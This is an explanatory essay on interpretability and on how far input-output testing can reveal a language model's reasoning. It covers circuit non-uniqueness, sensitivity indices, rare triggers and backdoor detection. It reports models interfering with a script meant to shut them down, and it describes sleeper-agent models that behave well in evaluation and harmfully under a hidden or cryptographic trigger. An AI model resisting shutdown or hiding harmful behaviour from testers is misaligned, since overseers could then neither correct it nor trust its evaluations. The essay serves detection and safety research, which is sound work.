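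In May 2026 ARC reported progress on a different problem, predicting a network's average output without running it. The method in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does this more accurately than sampling when the network is wide. It was applied to untrained networks with random weights, so the result does not explain any trained behaviour, and ARC calls it an early step. Entrants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge are competing to improve on the method, for a prize pool of at least $100,000. One motive for the work, which ARC sets out in *Competing with sampling*, is that structural estimates could reveal events too rare to find by sampling.

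### The dispute over how far this can go

If a network with 432 weights is this hard to understand, someone might reasonably doubt that researchers will ever understand one with billions. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. They write that language models are complex systems, and that scientists do not study such systems by tracing their smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not follow individual molecules of air.

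Their argument about compression is harder to answer. An advanced model's weights occupy terabytes, while a person can follow an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are. Korznikov and colleagues' results on rare features are an example of this.

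Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after they performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

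The compression argument applies to explanations of a whole model. It is much weaker against an explanation of one decision, since the loan auditor wants to know whether and how the model used the postcode and does not need an explanation of everything else it does. ARC accepts part of the argument. It wants estimates that computers can derive from a network's structure, whether or not a person could follow them, so it describes its approach as "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

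Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity spread across many neurons. This still requires white-box access, so they are not recommending that researchers rely on inputs and outputs instead. They disagree with circuit researchers about the level at which to study a model's internals. Nanda thinks several levels are worth trying. He compared the question to medicine when speaking to Wiblin, saying that doctors treat bodies but many cancer treatments came from studying cells.

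Nanda has given up on reverse-engineering models completely, which he now thinks is probably impossible in the time available. He still thinks the work is worth continuing because partial understanding is useful if developers combine it with other safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. In his view, detecting deceptive models with moderate reliability would be very valuable, even though it could never prove a model safe. Wiblin objected that the deception could be in the part that nobody understands. Nanda does not claim to have a solution, but he thinks no other area of safety research can offer proof of safety either.

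Nanda and ARC disagree about what to do next. ARC believes that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding small ones. Nanda says that work on small algorithmic tasks is no longer very productive. ARC's argument is strong if the goal is a guarantee, because a method that fails on 432 weights is unlikely to provide one for a language model. For an auditor with a specific suspicion, the addition circuit is a better guide to what is possible, since researchers learned something true and surprising about a commercial model without understanding most of it. Anthropic also reports that its tools found features related to a goal that a model had been trained to pursue and tended not to reveal.

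Nanda chooses his method to suit the problem. His team investigated reports that models would interfere with a script about to shut them down in the middle of a set of maths problems. They began by reading the chains of thought, which suggested that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. The team then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the interference stopped completely. They ended the project there, without examining any activations.

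## Whether sensitivity results amount to understanding

Nanda's team learned what the models' interference with the shutdown script depended on and how to prevent it. Whether this counts as understanding how the models reasoned depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers of science were debating long before language models existed.

### The argument from what-if questions

The case for a yes is short:

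1. To understand a system is to be able to answer what-if questions about it.
2. Sensitivity analysis answers what-if questions about a model.
3. So someone with a good sensitivity analysis of a model understands it.

The philosopher Jim Woodward (1997) gave an influential defence of the idea behind the first premise. He held that a good explanation shows both that an event was to be expected and how it would have differed if the conditions had been different. One of his examples is a derivation of the strength of an electric field, which a physicist can also use to work out what the field would have been under other conditions.

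*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* defines understanding as knowledge of what depends on what. People demonstrate understanding by drawing correct conclusions, many of them about what would have happened if something had been different. They can also often interact successfully with what they understand, because they know what their interventions will do. By this standard, the loan auditor who can say which changes to an application would reverse a refusal understands something about the model.

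Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, extends the idea to systems that nobody can follow step by step. His examples are the physicist Uzi Landman's simulations of atoms. In one, a nickel tip touched a sheet of gold and, to Landman's amazement, drew out a wire of gold atoms about a nanometre across as it withdrew. Experiments confirmed the effect some years later. In another, a lubricant in a tiny gap between two sliding surfaces formed ordered layers, which increased friction. Landman's team varied the motion of the surfaces and found that making the gap oscillate broke up the layers and reduced the friction.

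The laws behind these simulations were well known, but nobody could have derived the results from them by hand. Lenhard says that researchers can still get a feeling for such a model by varying its inputs and watching what happens, and he calls the result "understanding by control". A black-box tester does something close to this with a language model. Lenhard admits that understanding by control falls short of a theoretical explanation and describes it as a kind of surrogate for understanding in the established sense.

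An obvious objection to defining understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions is that someone could answer them without seeming to understand the model. A person with a table of every possible loan application and the model's decision on each could answer any what-if question about the inputs by looking it up. Anyone with black-box access could do the same by rerunning the model.

A better version of the premise requires people to work out the answers for themselves. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, propose a general criterion for when a theory is intelligible, and argue that which theories meet it depends on the context. A review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that scientists' skills are the crucial part of that context. In the book, scientists find a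 theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. The physicist Richard Feynman had similarly said that he felt he understood an equation if he could work out what its solution was like "without actually solving it".

The owner of the printed table fails this test, but an auditor who uses sensitivity analysis can pass it. After a few thousand runs, the auditor might know that a higher income helps most applicants, except those with very heavy debts, and could roughly predict many verdicts without running the model. This depends on the model having patterns simple enough to remember. If the effect of a postcode depended on everything else on the form, the auditor would have no short summary to learn.

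Whether sensitivity results amount to understanding also depends on which results the auditor keeps. In the worked example, Y = 2·X1 + X2·X3, the first-order index of X1 is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the first term were −2·X1, so someone who knew only the index could not tell whether raising X1 raises or lowers the output. Woodward requires knowing how the outcome would change. The original runs or a plot of the output against X1 would show this, but the index gives only a share of the variance.

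Sensitivity analysis answers what-if questions only for the factors the analyst varied, over the range the analyst sampled. An auditor who varied only postcodes and incomes cannot say how a different surname would have affected the output. This limits the auditor's understanding but doesn't show that the auditor has none. A hydrologist's knowledge of rivers has limits too, and Woodward asks only that an explanation answer a range of what-if questions.

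A more serious gap is that some what-if questions concern the inside of the model, such as whether it would still have refused the loan if it had not represented the neighbourhood at all. An auditor who can change only the text cannot directly answer them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial, which can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Philosophers who study mechanisms commonly hold that a correct account of inputs and outputs does not count as a mechanism, because it leaves out the steps in between.

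Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver considers even the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse incomplete, because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Some also argue that some causal explanations describe no mechanism. On that view, "the model refused her because of her postcode" explains the refusal, even though it doesn't describe how the postcode had its effect.

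### The argument from different computations

The argument for a no starts from the word "reasoning":

1. To understand a model's reasoning is to know which computation produced its answers.
2. Different computations can give the same answer to every input.
3. So knowing a model's inputs and outputs, however thoroughly, is not enough to understand its reasoning.

The second premise is easy to demonstrate with addition. One program adds two numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a stored table with 10,000 entries. Another adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens. A third estimates the rough size of the sum, works out the last digit exactly and combines the two, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do. Suppose all three are always right.

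Suppose an analyst runs a variance-based sensitivity analysis on each program, with the four digits as the factors. The digits are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so each has a variance of 8.25. The sum multiplies each tens digit by 10, so a tens digit contributes 10² × 8.25 = 825 to the variance of the sum, while a ones digit contributes 8.25. The total variance is 2 × 825 + 2 × 8.25 = 1,666.5. Each tens digit therefore has an index of 825/1,666.5, or about 0.495, and each ones digit has an index of about 0.005. The analyst could also take only the last digit of the answer as the output.

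| Output and index | Each tens digit | Each ones digit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sum, first-order | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Whole sum, total-order | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Last digit, first-order | 0 | 0 |
| Last digit, total-order | 0 | 1 |

Knowing only one of the ones digits does not narrow down the last digit of the sum, but the two together determine it. From these results, an analyst who had never heard of addition would learn that the last digit depends on both ones digits together and on nothing else.

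All of these numbers are the same for all three programs. The formulas for the first-order and total-order indices use only the output and the distribution of the inputs, so if two programs give the same output for every input, each average and variance in the formulas is the same for both.

The indices can even miss a step that a program takes, because an interaction inside a computation need not appear in the function it computes. In the carrying program, the ones digits act together to produce the carry, which looks like an interaction, but the indices for the whole sum show none. Adding 6 and 9, for example, gives a last digit of 5 and a carry worth 10, which together make 15, so the jump in the carry exactly cancels the drop in the last digit.

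Choosing inputs more cleverly would not help a tester distinguish two programs that agree on every input. Suppose the tester chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. Both programs give the same answer to the first question, so the tester asks both the same second question and again gets the same answer. This continues however many questions the tester asks, so the tester must reach the same conclusion about both programs. The proof assumes that the tester sees only the answers. Someone who could also time the programs might notice that one takes longer than the other.

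The claim that understanding reasoning means knowing the computation gets its best-known support from a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything a person might say. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and replies with the next line. It would respond sensibly to everything, but it does no thinking of its own. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information, and that even all of a system's potential behaviour does not determine whether it is intelligent.

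If Block is right, someone could know everything about a system's behaviour and still not know whether it was reasoning. His argument is about intelligence, however, and does not imply that every internal difference matters. He also imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work differently, as if another engineer had designed them, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". Someone who finds that two systems compute differently therefore still has to decide whether the difference matters.

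Nobody could build Block's machine, because the list would be far too long. That doesn't harm his argument about what intelligence is, but it helps an auditor. A table for adding two 20-digit numbers would need 10⁴⁰ entries, so if a model of known size adds such numbers reliably, the auditor can rule out a complete lookup table. Input tests combined with a limit on memory can therefore reveal something about the computation, but they would not show whether the model carries digits or combines a rough sum with an exact last digit, since both methods need little memory.

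Partial memorisation is a more realistic worry. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner suggest treating memorisation as the default hypothesis about a language model's successes, to be rejected only on evidence. They compare a model that memorises to a student who copies answers from a key found online. Neural networks can certainly do this, since they can learn randomly assigned labels for millions of examples. Millière and Buckner argue that memorisation can't account for everything language models do, but that ruling it out still leaves open what the models do instead.

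The neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels of analysis in the 1970s and early 1980s, and they help clarify what each method studies.

| Level | What it describes | For addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system computes, and why | The sum of two numbers, for instance to total a bill |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps it uses | Decimal digits and carrying, or a memorised table |
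| Implementational | The physical parts that carry out the steps | A brain, a chip or the gears of an old cash register |

Sensitivity analysis partly describes what the system computes. The argument that this does not amount to understanding is that understanding requires knowing the algorithm. A modeller who wrote the equations of a flood simulation already knows the algorithm, but the loan auditor does not.

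White-box access does not automatically provide the algorithm either, because someone still has to find its steps in the arithmetic. A researcher with every weight of a language model could write the model out as one enormous formula, but Millière and Buckner point out that the formula alone would not explain how the model behaves in any particular context. They call it a fallacy to think that describing a model as "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" settles what it is doing.

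### Several circuits for one network

Finding those steps poses a similar problem. *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, one of a series of posts about choosing between explanations of a network, uses a very small network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers listed every subcircuit, meaning every version of the network with some neurons and connections deleted, and found several that gave the right answer for all four possible inputs.

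The researchers then tried to break the tie by adding random noise to the inputs and by using values outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. The two leading subcircuits, numbers 34 and 44, tracked the full network about equally well. In another network, trained without noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on inputs outside the training range. The researchers could not determine which subcircuit explained the network by testing only inputs and outputs.

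A defender of sensitivity analysis can use this result against circuit research. If several circuits fit the same network, researchers who present one of them have not identified the computation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made this point with a slightly larger XOR network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. XOR can be built as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

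Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found both, in 159 different placements. All of these passed a stringent test, which required the network's output to change exactly as the algorithm predicted when the researchers replaced an internal value with one from another input.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Explanations at different levels, such as Marr's, can be compatible, so Méloux and colleagues kept the level and the purpose fixed. The interpretations they counted therefore compete with one another.

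Results similar to those for logic gates have since appeared in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is the villain, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer is the hero, Simba. The model then answered "Simba". This worked on 28 of 32 such questions across three small models.

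Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change which answer the model preferred. This was much more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had high confidence (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that no connection was uniquely essential even in an explanation with only three connections.

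Different circuits found for the same task can be parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D A B C, the model has to produce D. Circuits extracted with common words looked different from those extracted with rare words. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the other, and a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The researchers concluded that the search procedure had been picking out different parts of one mechanism. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven methodological choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether non-uniqueness is harmless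 in each case.

They can test it because they can intervene on the internals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of what intervention adds. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. The signal could travel through A, through B, or through both. If a researcher sets only A or only B to 0, the output still equals X. All three explanations fit, and choosing the simplest does not help because A and B are interchangeable.

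Now suppose that the researcher sets X to 0 and forces A to 1. The network outputs 1. If only B mattered, it would have output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters, so both must matter, which the researcher could not have shown by changing X alone.

The example also illustrates a general rule. If some explanation fits the network exactly, each new test can rule out candidate explanations but never add any. A researcher who can change activations can also run every input test, so white-box access never leaves more candidates than black-box access, and it often leaves fewer. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates.

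Interventions only partly resolved the tie between subcircuits 34 and 44 in the small XOR network. When the researchers intervened on neurons that the subcircuits shared with the full network, number 34 predicted the effects slightly better than number 44. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post in the series, treated each subcircuit as a single component and patched activations between runs. Number 34 then did clearly better, but several versions of it, with the same neurons and different connections between them, all scored the same. Pushing neurons outside the circuit to extreme values also disrupted the output, which suggests that the circuit's boundary was somewhat artificial.

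Interventions can also give a misleading impression of success. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a small model name capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values regardless of the question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

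Methods that only read activations need checks as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes classifiers trained to detect whether a film review was positive from the activations of the language model BERT. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layer in untrained copies of BERT with random weights. The remedy is to run the whole analysis on such copies and count only results that exceed those from the copies.

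Non-uniqueness therefore weakens the argument that sensitivity analysis does not count as understanding, because examining a model's internals does not automatically reveal the one true computation either. Circuit research still has an advantage, since researchers can run further experiments on the internals after they have run out of input tests.

### Differences that never show in behaviour

Perhaps nobody needs to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient. Similarly, if a memorised table and a program that carries digits always give the same sums, a shopkeeper has no reason to care which one the till uses.

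Philosophers have defended a general version of this reply. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who thought a robot that used language just as people do would have as much claim as a human speaker to know what its words meant, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. As Block reads him, internal processing matters only as far as it affects actual and potential behaviour.

For safety, this seems right as far as it goes. If two models would give the same output for every possible input, and nobody ever changed either of them, neither could cause a harm through its outputs that the other would not. But "potential behaviour" covers every input anyone might ever send, and no auditor has compared two models on all of them. An auditor has one model, a few thousand test results, and several explanations that fit those results but may differ on everything else. A difference that has not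 shown up so far could appear later in several ways.

**Inputs outside the tests.** The table for numbers up to 99 has no entry for 100 + 1, but the carrying program can add larger numbers. Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It was good at fooling people in short conversations, but rarely fooled anyone for long who set out to explore what it could do. A collapse in house prices might similarly reveal how the loan model uses postcodes, because a model that treats a postcode as a sign of weak collateral should react differently from one that treats it as a sign of ethnicity.

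Two addition programs that give the same outputs can behave differently after the same edit. Suppose an engineer changes what each program does with 6 and 9. In the table, changing the entry for 6 + 9 affects one sum out of 10,000. In the carrying program, the rule for 6 and 9 applies to both the ones column and the tens column, so changing it affects 199 sums. Language models that give the same outputs could likewise start to behave differently after further training. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped to date a journal article, so an edit meant to change sums could have changed dates as well.

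*Poking and Editing the Circuits* cites findings that a reasoning model's accuracy can vary by up to 9% between hardware setups, even with the same weights and no random sampling. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and these differences can change an early word and therefore the reasoning that follows. An explanation that covers only the outputs from one setup doesn't show which answers are this fragile.

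A bank might rely on a model's internals by installing a monitor that raises an alarm when the "neighbourhood" feature is active during a refusal. The monitor would be useless on a model that produced the same decisions without that feature.

The reply that hidden differences do not matter is therefore correct for Block's imaginary pair of systems, which would behave identically in every situation. It is much less reassuring for a model that developers update every few months and that people use in ways nobody tested. The reply is still useful, because it implies that circuit researchers who say a difference between two explanations matters should be able to describe a situation, such as a new input, an edit or an intervention, in which the two would lead to different results.

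### Four achievements

The two arguments turn out to share a standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model whose purpose is to answer a chosen set of questions about the real one. An explanation e is then as good as its average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. A sensitivity analysis can score very well if every question is about inputs and outputs, but it can't answer questions about what would happen if an activation were changed. Defenders of sensitivity analysis are right that understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, and critics are right that questions about the computation also matter for a model's reasoning. "Understanding" covers at least four different achievements, and a person can have some without the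 others.

| Achievement | What the person can do | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Say what the model will output before running it | Forecast the verdict on a new application |
| Controlling | Change the output in an intended way | Stop the postcode from causing refusals |
| Locating dependence | Say which inputs or components the output depends on | Show that changing only the postcode reverses the verdict |
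| Explaining the computation | Say which steps lead from input to output | Trace the postcode through the activations to the refusal |

Prediction does not require any of the other three. The bank could train a second network to copy the loan model's decisions, and that network might predict them very accurately while being just as hard to understand. A fair test of prediction uses applications unlike those the forecaster learned from, since many explanations can fit the old ones.

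People can also control a system without knowing how it works. Landman reduced the friction by making the gap oscillate, and Nanda's team stopped the interference by rewriting an instruction. Control over a model is convincing evidence of understanding only if the change works in other situations and affects nothing else. The Eiffel Tower edit passed its original tests but disturbed an unrelated answer.

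Sensitivity analysis is designed to find which inputs a model's output depends on, and with suitable controls it does this well. Knowing that the output depends on a factor can still be of little help in predicting it, since the index of 0.8 would be the same whether the factor raised or lowered the output. Patching similarly finds which components inside the network the output depends on, without explaining what each one computes.

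Even a correct explanation of the computation does not guarantee the other achievements. The physicist Paul Dirac observed that knowing the laws of nature does not let anyone foresee how a complicated system will behave, because the equations are too hard to solve. Lenhard calls this the complexity barrier. Because of it, a hydrologist who wrote every equation in a flood model still has to run the model. ARC's surprise accounting sets a strict standard for explanations of networks, and researchers have met it only for tiny networks. There is a more modest test for explanations of a single decision. If a researcher claims that the loan model refused an applicant because it inferred the applicant's ethnicity from the postcode, the researcher should be able to predict which refusals will become approvals when that inference is suppressed, and which will not.

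## Rare triggers in a large input space

A researcher explaining a refusal already has an example to study, but an auditor checking for harmful behaviour that no test has shown must find a failure before anyone can explain it. If the failure depends on a rare trigger, even a very large number of tests can miss it. The sensitivity indices for the parts of a dangerous trigger can also be negligible, even when calculated exactly.

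### A trigger made of many cues

Suppose the loan model has a trigger made of ten yes-or-no cues. One might be that the applicant is self-employed, and another that the form gives a middle name. Each cue is present in half of all applications, independently of the others. When all ten appear together, the model approves a ruinous loan, which counts as a harm of size 1. In every other case the harm is 0. If each X equals 1 when its cue is present and 0 when it is absent, the harm is

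Y = X1 · X2 · … · X10

All ten cues appear in a fraction p = 1/2¹⁰ of applications, or 1 in 1,024, and the variance of Y is p(1 − p). Learning that one cue is present doubles the chance of harm to 2p, and learning that it is absent reduces the chance to 0. Both values differ from the average by p, so their variance is p², and the first-order index of each cue is

S = p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1/1,023

A cue makes a difference only when the other nine are all present, which has probability 2p. The harm is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a variance of ¼. The total-order index of each cue is therefore

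T = (2p × ¼) / (p(1 − p)) = 512/1,023 ≈ 0.5

These fractions come from counting sets of factors. Ten factors form 1,023 sets, from single factors and pairs up to all ten together, and each set accounts for an equal share of this function's variance. Each cue forms one set by itself and belongs to 512 sets in total.

The total-order index correctly shows that every cue matters, almost entirely through interactions. But the analyst has to estimate the index from runs of the model, and the runs contain no sign of the trigger until one of them sets it off. A thousand random applications all miss it with probability (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.38. In that case every output is zero, so there is no variance to divide among the cues.

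| | Ten cues | Thirty cues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that cause the harm | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| First-order index of each cue | 1/1,023 | About 1 in 1.07 billion |
| Total-order index of each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that 1,000 random applications all miss | 0.38 | 0.999999 |
| Chance that 1,000,000 random applications all miss | Effectively 0 | 0.999 |

The usual procedure for estimating Sobol' indices does no better with thirty cues. With 1,000 rows in each table, it takes 32,000 runs, and the chance that any of them causes the harm is at most 3 in 100,000. One-at-a-time testing that starts from an application with none of the cues would never find the trigger, because no test would include more than one cue.

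### Variance and harm

A model's output also varies for reasons unrelated to the cues. If this variation adds a component with a variance of 1 to Y, the harm from ten cues contributes about 0.001 to the total variance, and the total-order index of each cue falls from 0.5 to about 0.0005. With thirty cues, each index falls to about 1 in 2 billion.

In theory, a modeller who fixes only factors with a total-order index of exactly 0 would keep these cues. But nobody can distinguish 0.0005 from 0 with an ordinary number of runs, so in practice factor fixing would discard them. If the modeller then sets each cue to "absent", the analysis will miss the harm, even though the model can still cause it.

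The calculation correctly shows that the cues account for very little of the variance, but variance does not measure harm. Every index would be the same if the ten cues together caused a benefit of size 1 instead of a harm of size 1. The indices also depend on the number the analyst assigns to the harm. An event of size h and probability p contributes about h·p to the average output but h²·p to the variance. If a ruinous loan counts as 100 instead of 1, the total-order index of each of the ten cues rises from 0.0005 to about 0.45. With thirty cues, the harm would have to count as about 33,000 before it made up half the variance. An analyst who wants the indices to reflect danger must first decide how bad each outcome is, which the model's outputs do not determine.

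### What a clean record allows

An auditor might count failures instead of computing indices. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is smaller when r is higher. So if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

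A million clean tests therefore allow a failure rate of up to 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The auditor would need three billion clean tests to lower that limit to one in a billion. The thirty-cue trigger would very probably pass a million tests, yet it has about a 61% chance of causing at least one ruinous loan in a billion applications.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the auditor recognises failures. Rewording 100 applications 10,000 times each does not give a million independent tests. The second assumption is less safe, because a small change in the inputs can greatly change how often a rare event occurs. If each of the thirty cues appeared in 90% of applications instead of half, the trigger would appear in 0.9³⁰ of them, or about 1 in 24. An attacker who knew the cues could set it off every time.

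Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, are concerned with events that almost never happen in testing. They point out that when an event's probability is well below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no cases, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Either might be tolerable if the inputs never changed, but the event could become much more likely in new conditions.

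### Changing the analysis

A sensitivity analyst can reply that the ordinary component hid the cues only because the analyst chose the wrong output. If the output is failure itself, recorded as 1 or 0, each cue again has a total-order index of about 0.5. But someone must define failure in advance, and the analyst must observe some failures to estimate the index. With thirty cues, failures would occur less than once per billion runs on average. A graded output, such as the model's score for "approve", would help if the score rose a little with each cue, but not if the trigger had no effect until every cue was present.

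The analyst can also group all thirty cues into one factor, which has a first-order index of 1 because the cues together determine whether the harm occurs. If the trigger requires every cue to be present, switching them all from "absent" to "present" reveals the harm in a single run. But if the trigger requires, for example, being self-employed and lacking a middle name, that run misses it. The analyst therefore has to know which value of each cue is dangerous, and there are 2³⁰ combinations to choose from. The analyst also needs a list of the cues, which nobody has for ordinary text.

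The most effective reply is to search for bad inputs deliberately. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, turns such a search into an estimate of how often failures happen in normal use. The analyst samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability of this input in normal use / probability of this input in the new sample

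Suppose the analyst makes each of the thirty cues present 90% of the time. A thousand runs should then include about 42 failures. Each failure has a weight of (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the estimated failure rate is 42 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ / 1,000, which is close to the true rate of 1 in 1.07 billion. The typical error is about 15%, and sampling the cues at their original rates would take many billions of runs to match it.

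However, the method works only if the analyst knows which kinds of input to oversample and the search finds failures. If it finds none, the estimated failure rate is 0, whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

The difficult part is finding the first failing application. Once the search has found one, one-at-a-time testing becomes very useful. The analyst can remove each cue from that application in turn and see the harm disappear, so thirty runs identify all thirty cues.

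### Backdoored models

Researchers test methods for detecting hidden triggers on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Here the flaw is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. The best-known study is by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who called their models sleeper agents. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), these models behaved helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the context, such as a certain year in the prompt, suggested that they were in real use. A date looks normal in a prompt, whereas a person might notice the odd strings of characters that triggered many earlier backdoors.

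Sleeper agents pass standard safety evaluations, and ordinary safety training does not reliably remove the backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chua and colleagues, which found that reasoning models could also appear aligned in standard tests but behave harmfully when the trigger was present. These experiments show that a backdoor can go undetected in testing, but they do not show how often one would arise without being planted.

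Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the paper presents the scanner as a useful safeguard among others but unable to certify a large frontier model. By the rule of three, the absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of about one in five.

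An auditor may not need to find the trigger beforehand. The same paper describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. Given one run with imminent misbehaviour and one without, the classifier scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. It works even when researchers train it on general contrasting examples that do not include the trigger. A bank could use such a classifier to stop a bad decision as it happens, but the classifier would not reveal beforehand that the model had a backdoor.

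*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds text resembling a trigger without setting off the hidden behaviour. In a test on a public 7-billion-parameter reconstruction of a sleeper agent, the method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, the theme of the trigger, but none of them produced the hidden behaviour. For another model, whose trigger was a literary quotation, the method suggested role-play in an archaic style. A black-box tester who typed the deployment phrases would have seen only normal answers and might have concluded that deployment did not matter.

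*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that a trigger can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model. *Shared Latent Structures* investigates whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism, which would let one detector work on many of them. A form of adversarial training that targets activations also made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested, without using the trigger.

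White-box access clearly helps in these experiments, but the conditions are favourable. Researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew there was something to find and could check whether they had found it. A harmful response that developed during ordinary training might be less distinct from the rest of the model, and researchers would have no known answer to check their findings against.

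### Estimating failures that no test has produced

ARC, the nonprofit behind the *AlgZoo* networks, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without having to find an example. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but the model might detect other inconsistent details and infer that it is being tested. Cryptographic triggers are even harder to test for. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so nobody may be able to find an input that produces, say, a long string of zeros. A model could use such an output as its trigger.

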